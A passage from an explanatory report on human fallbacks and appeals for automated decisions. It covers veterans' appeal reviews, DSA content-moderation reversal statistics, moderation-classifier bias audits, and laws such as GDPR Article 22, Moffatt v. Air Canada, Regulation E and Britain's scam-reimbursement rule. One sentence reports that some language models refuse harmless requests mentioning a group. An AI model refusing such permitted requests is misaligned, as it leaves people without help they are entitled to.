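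Operators sometimes add another layer of people to check the reviewers. For almost 15 years, the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears former soldiers' appeals about disability and other benefits, had staff attorneys review a random 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions. An attorney who found a legal error wrote a memo so that the judge could correct the draft before the Board issued it. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) uses records of nearly 600,000 cases to compare the reviewed cases with the rest. Because the selection was random, the comparison works like an experiment.

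One purpose of the programme was to reduce remands, in which a higher court sends a case back for a new decision and the veteran has to wait again. The review made no measurable difference to remands, and the study was large enough that it would probably have detected a large benefit. Ho and colleagues largely blame the Board's accuracy target, which the Board could meet most easily by recording few errors. The attorneys could therefore judge errors differently from the court, and the Board could report high accuracy while the court kept returning cases.

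People made all the decisions and did all the reviews, so the result is not direct evidence about AI. It does show that a second expert reading of a file can fail to improve the outcome when recording fewer errors improves the organisation's own score. SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, quotes the study's conclusion that the programme was unlikely to fix the Board's longstanding quality problems. In a later review, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Board still had not fully assessed the causes of its most common errors.

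### What the work costs the staff

Automation often leaves staff with harder work. Suppose a team spends 5 minutes on each of 50 simple cases a day and 15 minutes on each of 50 difficult ones, 1,000 minutes in all. If a chatbot takes over every simple case, the number of cases falls by half but the work falls by only a quarter, to 750 minutes. If a manager then halved the team, it would have 500 minutes a day for 750 minutes of work. The backlog would keep growing, and the staff would have lost the easy cases that used to give them a rest.

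The IRS chat team shrank by 20% in the first half of 2025, from 159 employees to 127, as the government cut the agency's workforce. TIGTA examined 40 chat employees whose records suggested they handled several conversations at once, and confirmed that 24 did. Half of those 24 worked on one conversation while they had at least one other open with a taxpayer whose identity they had verified, which makes it easy to type one person's tax details into another person's chat. The IRS says it changed the software in April 2025 so that staff can open only one chat at a time. This protects taxpayers and makes the job easier, but each employee can now serve fewer people, so the queue will lengthen unless the agency hires more staff.

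By the time people reach an employee, they may have spent hours with a chatbot or months without their money, and they often take out their frustration on whoever answers. The IRS recorded 1,826 cases of threats or assaults involving its employees between October 2022 and August 2025, about 52 a month, according to TIGTA's *Snapshot*. No evidence links these cases to failures of automation, and people have long threatened tax collectors for other reasons. Protection for employees was incomplete. Those whom auditors interviewed at eight public offices did not know they had to report threats to TIGTA's investigators, and the offices displayed no guidance on how to do so.

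Staff can also take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) called this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the legal and moral responsibility when a complex system fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. In both, public accounts focused on the operators' errors and paid less attention to the confusing or incomplete information they had received from the equipment.

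Fallback staff are in a similar position if their name is on the decision but they have two minutes to make it and cannot see the evidence. The argument does not excuse every mistake, because some reviewers are careless even with enough time and information. Uber attributed the mistakes in the Manjang case to human error. To judge whether that was fair to the employees, the tribunal would have needed to know how long they had for each photograph, what their screens showed, and whether they could send the complaint to the right team.

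## Appeals against content moderation: who uses them and what reversals show

A person who also loses the second decision may still be able to appeal. Some of the largest published figures on appeals come from content moderation, where online platforms decide which posts to remove and which accounts to suspend. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires all but the smallest platforms to let people contest these decisions and to publish how many they reverse.

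### The route for a user in the European Union

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* describes a photographer in Czechia who posted an artistic nude on Facebook with both nipples blurred, in line with the rules of Facebook's owner, Meta. Meta removed the photograph anyway. In December 2025 the photographer took the case to the Centre, an independent body that reviews platforms' decisions. The Centre overturned the removal and recommended showing the photograph only to adults. Meta restored it in March 2026.

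The adopted text of the DSA, which the Council of the EU (2022) published, gives users four steps.

| Step | Time limit | Cost to the user | Does the result bind the platform? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice (Article 17) | By the time the restriction starts | None | It is the platform's own decision |
| Internal complaint (Article 20) | The user has at least six months to complain; the platform must answer in a "timely" manner | None | It must reverse a decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds, but it judges this itself |
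| Out-of-court body (Article 21) | 90 days, or up to 180 for highly complex disputes | None, or a nominal fee | No |
| Court | Depends on national law | Depends on national law | Yes |

The notice must state the facts, the rule the platform applied, any use of automation, and how to challenge the decision. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, so software cannot make them alone. People who reported a post have the same right to complain if the platform leaves it up.

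A user may choose any out-of-court body that a national regulator has certified, and the wording does not appear to require an internal complaint first. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and refunds the user's reasonable expenses. If the platform wins, the user does not have to cover its costs unless the user clearly acted in bad faith. Both sides must engage in good faith, but the body cannot impose a settlement. The user can go to court at any stage.

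None of these three articles requires a platform to restore a post or account while an appeal is open. Someone who earns a living through a suspended account therefore goes without that income until the appeal succeeds, if it does.

### How many people win

Users have contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems since the DSA took effect, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms rather than the law, so the company that hears a complaint has nearly always written and applied the rule itself.

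Kieran Maynard's blog post *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up figures from the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. The platforms decided 45.3 million complaints and reversed their original decision, at least in part, in 39.1% of them. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did not publish the outcomes. Depending on those outcomes, the overall reversal rate could be from 28% to 56%.

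The reversal rate was 9.6% at YouTube, 46.2% at TikTok and 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. A shop may restore a listing after the seller corrects it or sends a missing document, even if the original decision was right, so SHEIN's high rate doesn't prove that it was the most careless.

Reversal rates can also depend on whether duplicate appeals are counted. Automattic, which owns the blogging site Tumblr, reported that it approved 42% of users' appeals, rejected 48% and classed 10% as duplicates. Without the duplicates, the reversal rate would be 47%.

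Complaining also carries a small risk. Under Article 23, platforms must warn people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded complaints, then temporarily stop processing their complaints if they continue. Maynard counted about 1.65 million such suspensions in the half-year, 1.52 million of them at YouTube. Some were presumably for spam, but a legitimate user who kept complaining about an uncorrected mistake could also have their complaints suspended.

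Very few people take their complaint beyond the platform. The largest platforms reported 14,989 out-of-court disputes in the same six months, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints they decided. Many users may not know the option exists. Appeals Centre Europe accuses platforms of making no progress in telling users about it, which the DSA requires them to do.

### Winning by default

The Centre received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible. It handled nine times as many eligible disputes in the last month as in the first. A decision took 65 days on average.

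To review a case, the Centre asks the platform for the disputed content. If the platform has not sent it within 30 days, the Centre may decide for the user by default, as it did in 72% of its roughly 10,200 decisions. In the rest, it examined the content and overturned the platform's decision 59% of the time. These proportions varied widely by type of dispute.

| What the user disputed | Share decided by default | Decisions after a review | Overturned on review |
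|---|---|---|---|
| The platform left a post up | About a third | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| The platform removed the user's post | About two-thirds | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| The platform suspended the user's account | Nearly all | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

The Centre can often use the user's link to view a post that is still online, but it relies on the platform to provide removed posts and the contents of suspended accounts. Some platforms replied that they could not find the content, even when the user had supplied all the agreed details. Others sent only the short biography from the user's profile, which is little help in judging whether the user broke a rule.

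A default decision is a procedural win for the user. Appeals Centre Europe has not established that the suspension was a mistake, so it cannot give the platform a reason to reverse the suspension, and the platform can ignore the decision in any case. Users usually care more about the account than the ruling, and the Centre hears every week from frustrated people who feel the process has let them down. Because the DSA makes platforms pay the fees when a user wins, a default decision may cost the platform money without giving the user anything.

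Platforms may also fail to carry out decisions that users win after a full review. Three civil society organisations brought more than 1,000 disputes about hateful posts that the Centre was able to review, and it overturned the platforms' decisions in 68% of them. It knows of only a handful of cases in which the platform then carried out the Centre's decision. The DSA requires platforms to publish the share of out-of-court decisions they implement, but the Centre still does not get consistent information about what happens to its own decisions, so nobody can calculate a completion rate for its users.

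Maynard reports that 85.5% of the out-of-court disputes decided in late 2025 went against the platform. This figure may be so high because it includes defaults. If the Centre counted its own defaults as defeats for the platform, its rate would be 88% instead of 59%. Maynard suggests that stronger cases or overly generous self-review could explain the figure, but defaults are a simpler explanation.

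Even the 59% comes from an unrepresentative set of cases, because the platforms determined which content the Centre saw. A platform that sent mostly cases it expected to win would lower the rate. A platform that failed to find older or more complicated cases might raise or lower it.

### Meta's account bans

From the spring of 2025, many Facebook and Instagram users complained that Meta had banned them by mistake. BBC News reported that Meta had wrongly accused some of them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation, and had restored several accounts after journalists contacted its press office. Meta acknowledged a technical error that affected some Facebook groups, but did not accept that it had a wider problem with individual accounts.

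Nobody outside Meta knows how many of the bans were mistakes, and out-of-court appeals have revealed little. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, but Meta provided the content in fewer than 100 of them. Even if the Centre overturned a third of those suspensions, fewer than one in 100 of the users who appealed would have obtained a finding that Meta was wrong.

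The Centre's 35% overturn rate for suspensions covers TikTok as well as Meta, and most of the suspensions it reviewed were justified under the platform's rules. Some of the people who won by default may not have been legitimate users, but the 35% rate can't be used to estimate how many were, because the platforms did not send the Centre their content.

People accused of sharing child sexual abuse material, the most damaging accusation, have fewer options. The Centre does not accept disputes about such material or about hacked accounts, so a person whom Meta falsely accused of sharing it would have to find another certified body or go to court.

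Some banned users paid for Meta Verified, a subscription that includes access to support staff, and several complained that it had not helped. The subscription fee is part of t in the burden formula, the cost of trying the fallback. Unlike most such costs, it goes to the company that may have made the mistake. Article 20 guarantees a free complaint but not a conversation with an employee, so platforms can charge for one.

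### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

People who appeal are not a random sample of those a platform has acted against. Someone who knows they broke a rule has less reason to appeal than someone who is sure they did not. Whether people appeal also depends on the time and effort involved and on whether they noticed the removal. Ranking platforms by reversal rate can put them in the wrong order, even though Maynard calls that rate the closest thing to "a self-graded error rate".

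In the invented example below, both platforms review appeals perfectly, reversing every mistake they see and nothing else.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Removed by mistake | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Mistaken removals that users appeal | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Correct removals that users appeal | 1,900 | 8,000 |
| Reversal rate | 51% | 20% |
| Error rate | 5% | 20% |
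| Completion rate | 40% | 10% |

Platform B makes four times as many mistakes as platform A and corrects a much smaller share of them, but its reversal rate is less than half of platform A's. A journalist who had only the reversal rates would wrongly criticise platform A. In practice, reviewers also make mistakes, which moves the reversal rate even further from the error rate.

### What a count of reversals can prove

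The number of reversals can at least establish a minimum number of mistakes. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, set out the reasoning. All three work at Meta. If a platform removes a post and later reverses the decision on the same evidence and under the same rules, it has conceded that the removal was wrong by its own standard. This gives

F ≥ (1 − ε) × R

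F is the number of wrongful removals, R is the number that the platform reversed after an appeal, and ε is the share of those reversals that the platform made for reasons other than admitting an error, such as goodwill, a rule change or new evidence from the user.

Suppose a platform removes a million posts and has promised that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong, which allows 30,000 mistakes. It then reverses 47,000 removals. If every reversal corrected a real error, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong and the platform missed its target. It could have met the target only if at least 17,000 of the reversals (36.2%) did not correct real errors.

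This works no matter who appeals. Wrongly treated users who don't appeal can only add to the number of mistakes, so a biased sample makes the minimum too low but never too high. It also works before all the appeals are in. In the example, the platform has exceeded its limit once it makes its 30,001st genuine reversal, when about 64% of the eventual total has arrived.

The same method can help measure how much harmful content a platform misses. If a platform removed a million posts and later took down another 140,000 that it had wrongly left up until users reported them, it originally caught at most 87.7% of the posts that broke its rules. This holds only if the million includes all such posts removed by any team or program.

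A low number of reversals doesn't show that a platform makes few mistakes, because wrongful removals may go unappealed. If a platform reverses 10,000 of a million removals, its error rate could be 1% or 20%, and only a sample of the removals that nobody appealed would narrow the range. The platform could also lower the number of reversals by rejecting more appeals, without correcting any mistakes. A mistake here means a removal that goes against the platform's own policy, so neither reversals nor a sample would reveal that the policy itself is unfair.

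The reversals must also belong to the same set of removals, or the comparison can mislead. TikTok (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy on about 27.8 million removals in the first half of 2025, which implies an error rate of 0.8%. In the second half, it removed about 112 million items in the EU, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million as platform details 112 million content removals*. Maynard's figures imply that TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions in the same period. Dividing these reversals by the second-half removals gives 6.4%, eight times the error rate implied for the first half.

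That calculation does not show that TikTok's accuracy figure was false. Complaints can also concern suspended accounts and posts that a platform left up, and some of the reversals probably related to earlier removals. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) explains that the reports for the second half of 2025 were the first in a common EU format. A change in what TikTok counted may be why its reported removals quadrupled.

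A proper test would also need a target that the platform set in advance. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the DSA requires platforms to publish their accuracy but not to commit to any level of it. The DSA also doesn't define accuracy, so a platform may define it as the share of decisions that nobody overturned, in which case no number of reversals could contradict the published figure.

The paper is theoretical. Its figures are illustrations, and the researchers did not apply the method to Meta's records or anyone else's. The inequality is sound, but it is not yet known whether platforms can match each reversal to the right removal, or whether reversals ever exceed a realistic target.

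### Whose posts platforms remove

*Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences for Conservative, Transgender, and Black Social Media Users* (Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues, 2021) reports a US survey of 909 adults. When asked about removals in the past year for reasons they disagreed with, 29% said a site had removed their content and 12% said a site had removed their account.

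| Group | Lost content | Lost an account |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender | 46% | 19% |
| Cisgender | 26% | 10% |
| Conservative | 34% | 21% |
| Moderate | 25% | 10% |
| Black | No significant difference from white people | 16% |
| White | No significant difference from Black people | 10% |

These rates do not show which groups experienced the most moderation mistakes, so the researchers asked 207 people from the three affected groups what had happened. Of the 66 transgender participants, 14 said a site had removed posts as adult content even though the posts seemed to follow its rules. One person's cat videos had been flagged as sexual. Only two of the 70 conservatives reported a removal of this kind, but 14 had posted clearly false information. Black participants were more likely than the others to have had posts about racism or racial justice removed.

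Haimson and colleagues concluded that the posts conservatives lost had mostly broken site rules, whereas transgender and Black users more often lost posts that were allowed or fell into a grey area. This conclusion is less well supported than the finding that all three groups reported more removals, because the researchers could not see the posts and relied on users' descriptions. They also disclosed that they were all politically liberal, which could have affected their judgement of borderline cases.

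An audit of moderation software avoids some of these problems, because the auditors can choose test posts and decide in advance which ones are hateful. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to five commercial services, including those of OpenAI, Amazon and Google. The services often treated words for a group, such as "black", as a sign of hate speech. They too often flagged harmless posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, replies that challenged hate speech, and slurs that members of a group had reclaimed.

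The services also missed hateful posts that avoided obviously hateful words, especially posts aimed at LGBTQIA+ people. Members of a group can therefore have harmless posts removed while attacks on them stay up. Some language models similarly refuse harmless requests that mention a group. The audit tested services that any website can buy, so the results may not apply to the systems the largest platforms build for themselves.

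Language may make platforms more likely to wrongly leave up hateful posts. The Slovak organisation digiQ brought disputes to Appeals Centre Europe about posts attacking Roma, migrants and other groups, nearly all of them in Slovak. The Centre overturned the platforms' decisions in 84% of the cases it reviewed. This shows that a specialist group could find many hateful posts that the platforms had wrongly left up, but 84% is not their error rate for Slovak, because digiQ picked the posts.

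### Who appeals

There seem to be no adequate public data on which groups appeal. The DSA requires platforms to report the number of complaints, the reasons for them, their outcomes and response times, but not any information about the people who complain. Haimson and colleagues' main survey asked about removals, not appeals. The Centre publishes which countries its disputes come from (Belgium, Lithuania and Cyprus have the most per head), but no figures on age, race, income or disability.

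Country figures are a poor guide to how easily individuals can appeal. Lithuania and Slovakia are both among the five countries with the most eligible disputes per head, even though people have to fill in the Centre's forms in one of seven languages, which do not include Lithuanian or Slovak. Organisations such as digiQ submit disputes in bulk, so these high rankings are weak evidence that an ordinary Slovak speaker could appeal easily.

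The gap in the data matters because a group that seldom appeals will seem to suffer few mistakes. Suppose 5% of a platform's removals are mistaken in each of two groups. If users successfully appeal 40% of the mistaken removals in the first group and 10% in the second, reversals will amount to 2% of removals in the first group and 0.5% in the second. If the target is an error rate of at most 1%, the platform misses it in both groups, but the reversals would reveal this only in the first. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and warn against using their method as evidence of fairness.

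A more elaborate appeal process may not feel fairer. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, ran a large online experiment in which people contested moderation decisions through different kinds of appeal. None of the designs made participants see the system as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control, than having no appeal. In their appeals, participants objected to the decision, the aims of moderation, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system.

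The experiment measured perceptions, so it does not show that appeals are useless. A person who gets an account back is better off even if the process seemed unfair. But an appeal about one post cannot settle an objection to the rules or to automation, and some appeal forms may not even let users make their case about the post. The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's appeals system makes it difficult for EU users to explain why they disagree or provide supporting evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Such shortcomings can lead to fines of up to 6% of a company's global revenue, according to the law firm RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026). Meta denies breaching the Digital Services Act and says it has changed its appeals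 tools to comply.

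## Laws and contracts that decide who pays

Even when an appeal succeeds, the person may still bear the losses caused by the delay. Laws and contracts determine how much of those losses passes to the operator. Some give people access to a human reviewer, while others change who has the burden of proof, who bears losses during the wait, or who bears the final loss.

### Rights to reach a person

Many recent rules concern access. The table shows the main ones.

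| Rule | Whom it covers | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law | People facing a fully automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | In most cases, human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | In force since 2018 |
| Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | People facing a significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest the decision | Fully in force since 5 February 2026 |
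| Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act | People affected by high-risk AI, including many systems used in hiring and credit | Oversight by trained staff with the authority to intervene | Start on 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products |
| Article 86 of the AI Act | People significantly affected by a decision based on high-risk AI | An explanation of the system's role in the decision | Depends on the postponed high-risk rules |
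| Memo M-25-21 from the White House budget office | People affected by federal agencies' high-impact AI | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate | Agencies had until April 2026 to comply |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Consumers who lose out from a consequential automated decision | Review by a trained person who can overturn it | Starts in January 2027 |
| California's Physicians Make Decisions Act | Members of health plans | A licensed professional, not just an algorithm, decides whether to deny care | In force since 2025 |
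| Spain's customer service law of December 2025 | Customers of large companies and essential services | A person on request | Companies have until late December 2026 to adapt |

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI in July 2026 through an amending law. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) summarises the law, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates. None of the three AI Act articles entitles a person to a new decision. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it uses their definition of high risk, so it is probably of little use until they take effect.

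Article 22 of the GDPR lets a company fully automate a significant decision if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When several companies are involved, each can say that another made the decision. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the EU's highest court, concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit information agency, sent the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that lenders made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case was concerned that nobody would owe her an explanation, because SCHUFA had not made the decision and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

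The judges rejected SCHUFA's argument and held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, according to National Law Review's *CJEU rules GDPR prohibition automated decision making applies credit scoring*. Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties under Article 22 therefore fall on the agency as well as the lender. The same reasoning might apply to a company that sells fraud scores or identity checks, if its customers nearly always follow the result. A proposed EU reform would have weakened Article 22, but an early compromise draft among member states left that change out, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*.

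Britain has replaced its version of the article. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, describes the new rules as "a right of challenge with safeguards" instead of a prohibition with exceptions, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026). The change leaves more to the person affected, who has to notice a mistake and object to it. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations are inconsistent about meaningful human involvement. Some organisations may therefore wrongly conclude that a person made the decision, and so that they owe the customer no safeguards.

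Most of these rights apply only to important decisions. *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (Elliott, 2026) describes the American state laws and the case of Amy Pollick, who lost $125 when hackers emptied her PayPal account. Four times, PayPal's chatbot offered her a human agent, she typed "Yes", and it repeated the offer. The state laws cover areas such as credit, housing, jobs, insurance and health care, and did not cover her loss. In 2024, the White House promised a federal rule that would let customers reach a person by pressing a single button, but no agency proposed one.

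Even where a person has a right to human review, neither Article 22 nor its British replacement sets out what they should receive while the review is open, so they can go without their money until it ends.

### A chatbot's mistake and the burden of proof

Reaching a person also helps little if the customer then has to prove facts that only the operator knows. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied within a week of buying the first ticket. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Moffatt and the airline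 could not agree on a refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, called this argument remarkable, since the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another.

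Moffatt had to prove the claim on the balance of probabilities, but the tribunal held Air Canada's failure to provide evidence against it. Moffatt said that an employee had quoted a bereavement fare of about C$380 each way. Air Canada denied all the allegations without stating the real fare, which it was best placed to know. The tribunal inferred that any evidence the airline had would not have supported its case, and used Moffatt's figure. Air Canada's contract defence also failed because the airline did not supply a copy of the terms it relied on.

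The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. In the burden formula, that total covered L, the final loss, but little of t, the cost of trying the fallback. Moffatt had no lawyer and received nothing for the time spent pursuing the refund over nearly 15 months.

The decision does not bind other courts, and it depended on the airline's carelessness. A company that tested its chatbot thoroughly might not be liable for a rare mistake. A company might also be able to leave the loss with the customer if it produced a clear contract term in evidence.

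### Regulation E and the loss during the wait

Regulation E, a US rule on electronic payments, requires a bank that needs more time to investigate a disputed payment to cover the disputed amount in the meantime (CFPB, *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors*).

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Report | The customer has 60 days after the bank sends the statement that shows the error. A phone call is enough to start the investigation. |
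| First 10 business days | The bank investigates and decides whether there was an error. |
| Up to 45 days | The bank may take this long only if it credits the disputed amount, with any interest due, by the tenth business day. The customer has full use of the money. |
| The bank finds an error | It corrects the error within one business day and refunds any fees it charged as a result. |
| The bank finds no error | It explains its findings in writing, provides the documents it relied on if asked, and may take back the credit after telling the customer. For five business days it honours cheques and regular payments that the credit would have covered, without an overdraft fee. |

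The time limits are longer in some cases, such as 90 days instead of 45 for debit card purchases in a shop. A bank may hold back up to $50 of the credit if it reasonably believes somebody made the transfer without permission. It may also require written confirmation of a phone report within ten business days, and it need not provide the credit if the customer does not send it. But it cannot delay the investigation while it waits.

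The rule also makes the bank gather much of the evidence, by requiring it to search its own records. The bank may not charge for the process if it made an error. The official commentary advises against charging even when the bank made no error, because fees could deter people from reporting real errors. By contrast, Anthropic charges for some blocked requests to deter repeated attempts.

Provisional credit costs the bank little if it can usually recover the money when a claim fails. Suppose 100 customers each dispute $500, and 40 of the claims fail. If the bank cannot recover the credit from four of those 40 customers, it loses $2,000. The other 60 customers can use their own money sooner. Crediting everyone does less harm than making everyone wait if going without $500 for several weeks would cost each of those 60 more than about $33.

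The ten-business-day deadline gives banks a reason to decide quickly, but not necessarily well, since a bank can avoid crediting the customer by rejecting the claim on the ninth day. Some banks also break the rule. *Error Resolution Under Regulation E*, published in the Federal Reserve's Consumer Compliance Outlook, says examiners have found banks that took longer than ten business days without crediting the customer, gave the credit late or left out the interest.

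The law behind Regulation E, which Congress passed in 1978, defines errors to include mistaken or unauthorised transfers and faulty bookkeeping, but does not mention frozen accounts. Pollick's stolen $125 looks like an unauthorised transfer, so she may have had a right to an investigation even though she had no right to a human agent. The rule would probably not help a customer in Ms J's position, whom Monzo locked out for more than seven months. The harm in the two cases is much the same, though, and a bank could let a locked-out customer use part of the balance while it investigates.

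### Charging whoever can prevent the error

The economic case for making operators pay for errors is that they will then prevent those that cost less to prevent than to compensate. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the party best placed to do this the "cheapest cost avoider". Suppose a system wrongly declines 1,000 customers a year at a cost of £200 each, and a better check costing £60,000 a year would prevent 700 of these mistakes. The check would avoid £140,000 of losses a year, so an operator that had to cover those losses would save £80,000 by buying it.

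| | Without the better check | With the better check |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the check | £0 | £60,000 |
| Losses from mistaken declines | £200,000 | £60,000 |
| Total | £200,000 | £120,000 |

If customers bear the losses, the operator gains only goodwill from spending £60,000 on the check, but if it has to compensate them in full, the check saves it £80,000 a year. Customers cannot buy the check themselves, and few could have prevented the mistake by being more careful. The argument for making the operator pay is strong for HMRC's Child Benefit suspensions, because HMRC could have prevented many of them by checking payroll records it already held. Compensation can do little when it comes years after the operator has made its choices, as it did in Robodebt.

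When both sides can prevent an error, full compensation may make customers less careful. To counter this, lawmakers can leave a small part of the loss with the customer or refuse compensation to people who were very careless, and Britain's rule on payment scams does both.

### Britain's rule on payment scams

In an authorised push payment scam, a fraudster tricks somebody into sending money from their own account. Any mistake the bank made was in letting the payment through. Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse eligible victims, normally within five business days. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. They can deduct up to £100 from a claim, need not pay more than £85,000, and can refuse a customer who was not cautious enough. The deduction and the caution test do not apply to people whose vulnerability affected their ability to protect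 themselves. The rule excludes international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a customer's own accounts.

Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), commissioned by the regulator, estimates that losses were 21% (£73 million) lower in the rule's first year than in 2023. The share of losses that firms reimbursed, including losses outside the rule, rose from 54% to 65%. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming scams cut those rates by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%. This fits the economic argument, because receiving firms had generally paid nothing before and the worst of them now had the most to lose. But firms with unusually bad figures in one period often improve in the next anyway, and the rule applied to all firms at once, so there was no comparison group. Interviews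 with the firms support the view that the rule was one important cause among several.

Fraudsters also seem to have adapted. Losses to international scams, which the rule does not cover, rose by £39 million a year between 2023 and 2025. Frontier Economics estimates that the rule's net benefit, after the firms' extra costs, is £17 million to £29 million a year. If the rule caused the whole rise in international scams, the range falls to −£4 million to £8 million. This lower range already includes the likely fall in scams that victims had not yet reported. Frontier Economics still thinks the true figure is probably positive, since scams would have grown without the rule.

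Online platforms and telecoms companies may be able to prevent these scams more cheaply than banks, but they pay nothing under the rule. Scams that start on online platforms account for 69% of cases and 30% of the money lost, and those that start with calls and texts account for another 12% of cases and 31% of the money. A social network might be able to remove a fraudulent advert before thousands of people see it, whereas a bank has to question each payment separately. But only the receiving bank can close the account that collects the money.

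### Higher prices, lost service and false claims

Opponents of such rules warn that customers will end up paying for them. Frontier Economics put the firms' extra costs at £44 million to £56 million a year, mostly for detecting and preventing fraud. Total reimbursement did not rise, because firms repaid a larger share of smaller losses. The evaluation did not measure whether prices went up, but if firms passed on all the extra costs, each adult in Britain would pay about £1 a year. That is a small amount for protection against a loss that can reach tens of thousands of pounds. Most firms saw reimbursement costs fall or rise by less than 0.5% of revenue, but at one firm they rose by 2.6%.

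A more serious objection is that operators will stop serving customers they consider risky. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* reports no evidence of firms leaving the market, but a bank can stay in business while closing some accounts or turning away some applicants. Some of the people and organisations Frontier Economics consulted worried that firms might stop serving riskier customers, and its evaluation lists harm to people seeking banking services among the costs it could not quantify. Extra checks already fall mainly on cryptocurrency and international payments, suspected criminal accounts and customers who may be vulnerable.

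The evidence on false claims is more reassuring. Firms rejected 0.5% of claims by value because the customer had invented the scam, and about 3% because the customer had not been careful enough. Some firms suspect that false claims are rising but say they lack the evidence to reject them. This is partly because firms bear the burden of proof and have to pay any claim they cannot show is false. More people may also exploit the rule as they learn about it, since only 24% of consumers knew about it in January 2025.

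Measures against false claims also cost honest victims money. Someone who loses £90 gets nothing if their bank deducts the full £100. Firms that had not joined an earlier voluntary scheme applied a deduction in 93% of cases, compared with 53% at firms that had. Delay has been less of a problem, as firms closed 82% of claims within five business days during the first 18 months (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026).

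The British rule makes banks pay for scams they let through but not for legitimate payments they stop. A bank can therefore reduce its costs by blocking more payments, which leaves customers to deal with the fallback. The regulator had earlier estimated that this friction would cost consumers £6 million to £25 million, which Frontier Economics did not include in its totals. If that is an annual figure, subtracting it from the firm's main estimate would leave a net result between −£8 million and £23 million. If banks also had to compensate customers for long, unjustified blocks, they would have a reason to avoid both kinds of mistake.

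## How to specify and test a fair and safe fallback

The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights sets out expectations for fallbacks. People should be able to find and use the fallback easily, whether by phone, on paper or in person. Operators should test this with disabled users and with people who had trouble with the automated system. Reviewers should be trained, including in how to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever the software recommends. The more a system could affect someone's rights or opportunities, the more staff its fallback should have. If a system could withhold wages or impose an immediate financial penalty, help should be available at once or, where possible, before the harm occurs.

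The White House also expected the operator to act on a successful review by entering the new decision in every part of the system, undoing the consequences of the old one and trying to prevent the same error from happening again. The operator was also expected to publish regularly the number of requests for help, any repeated requests, and the mean and maximum waits. These expectations were a starting point for later standards and never had the force of law. The document is now archived online and marked "frozen in time".

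### A specification for a benefit portal

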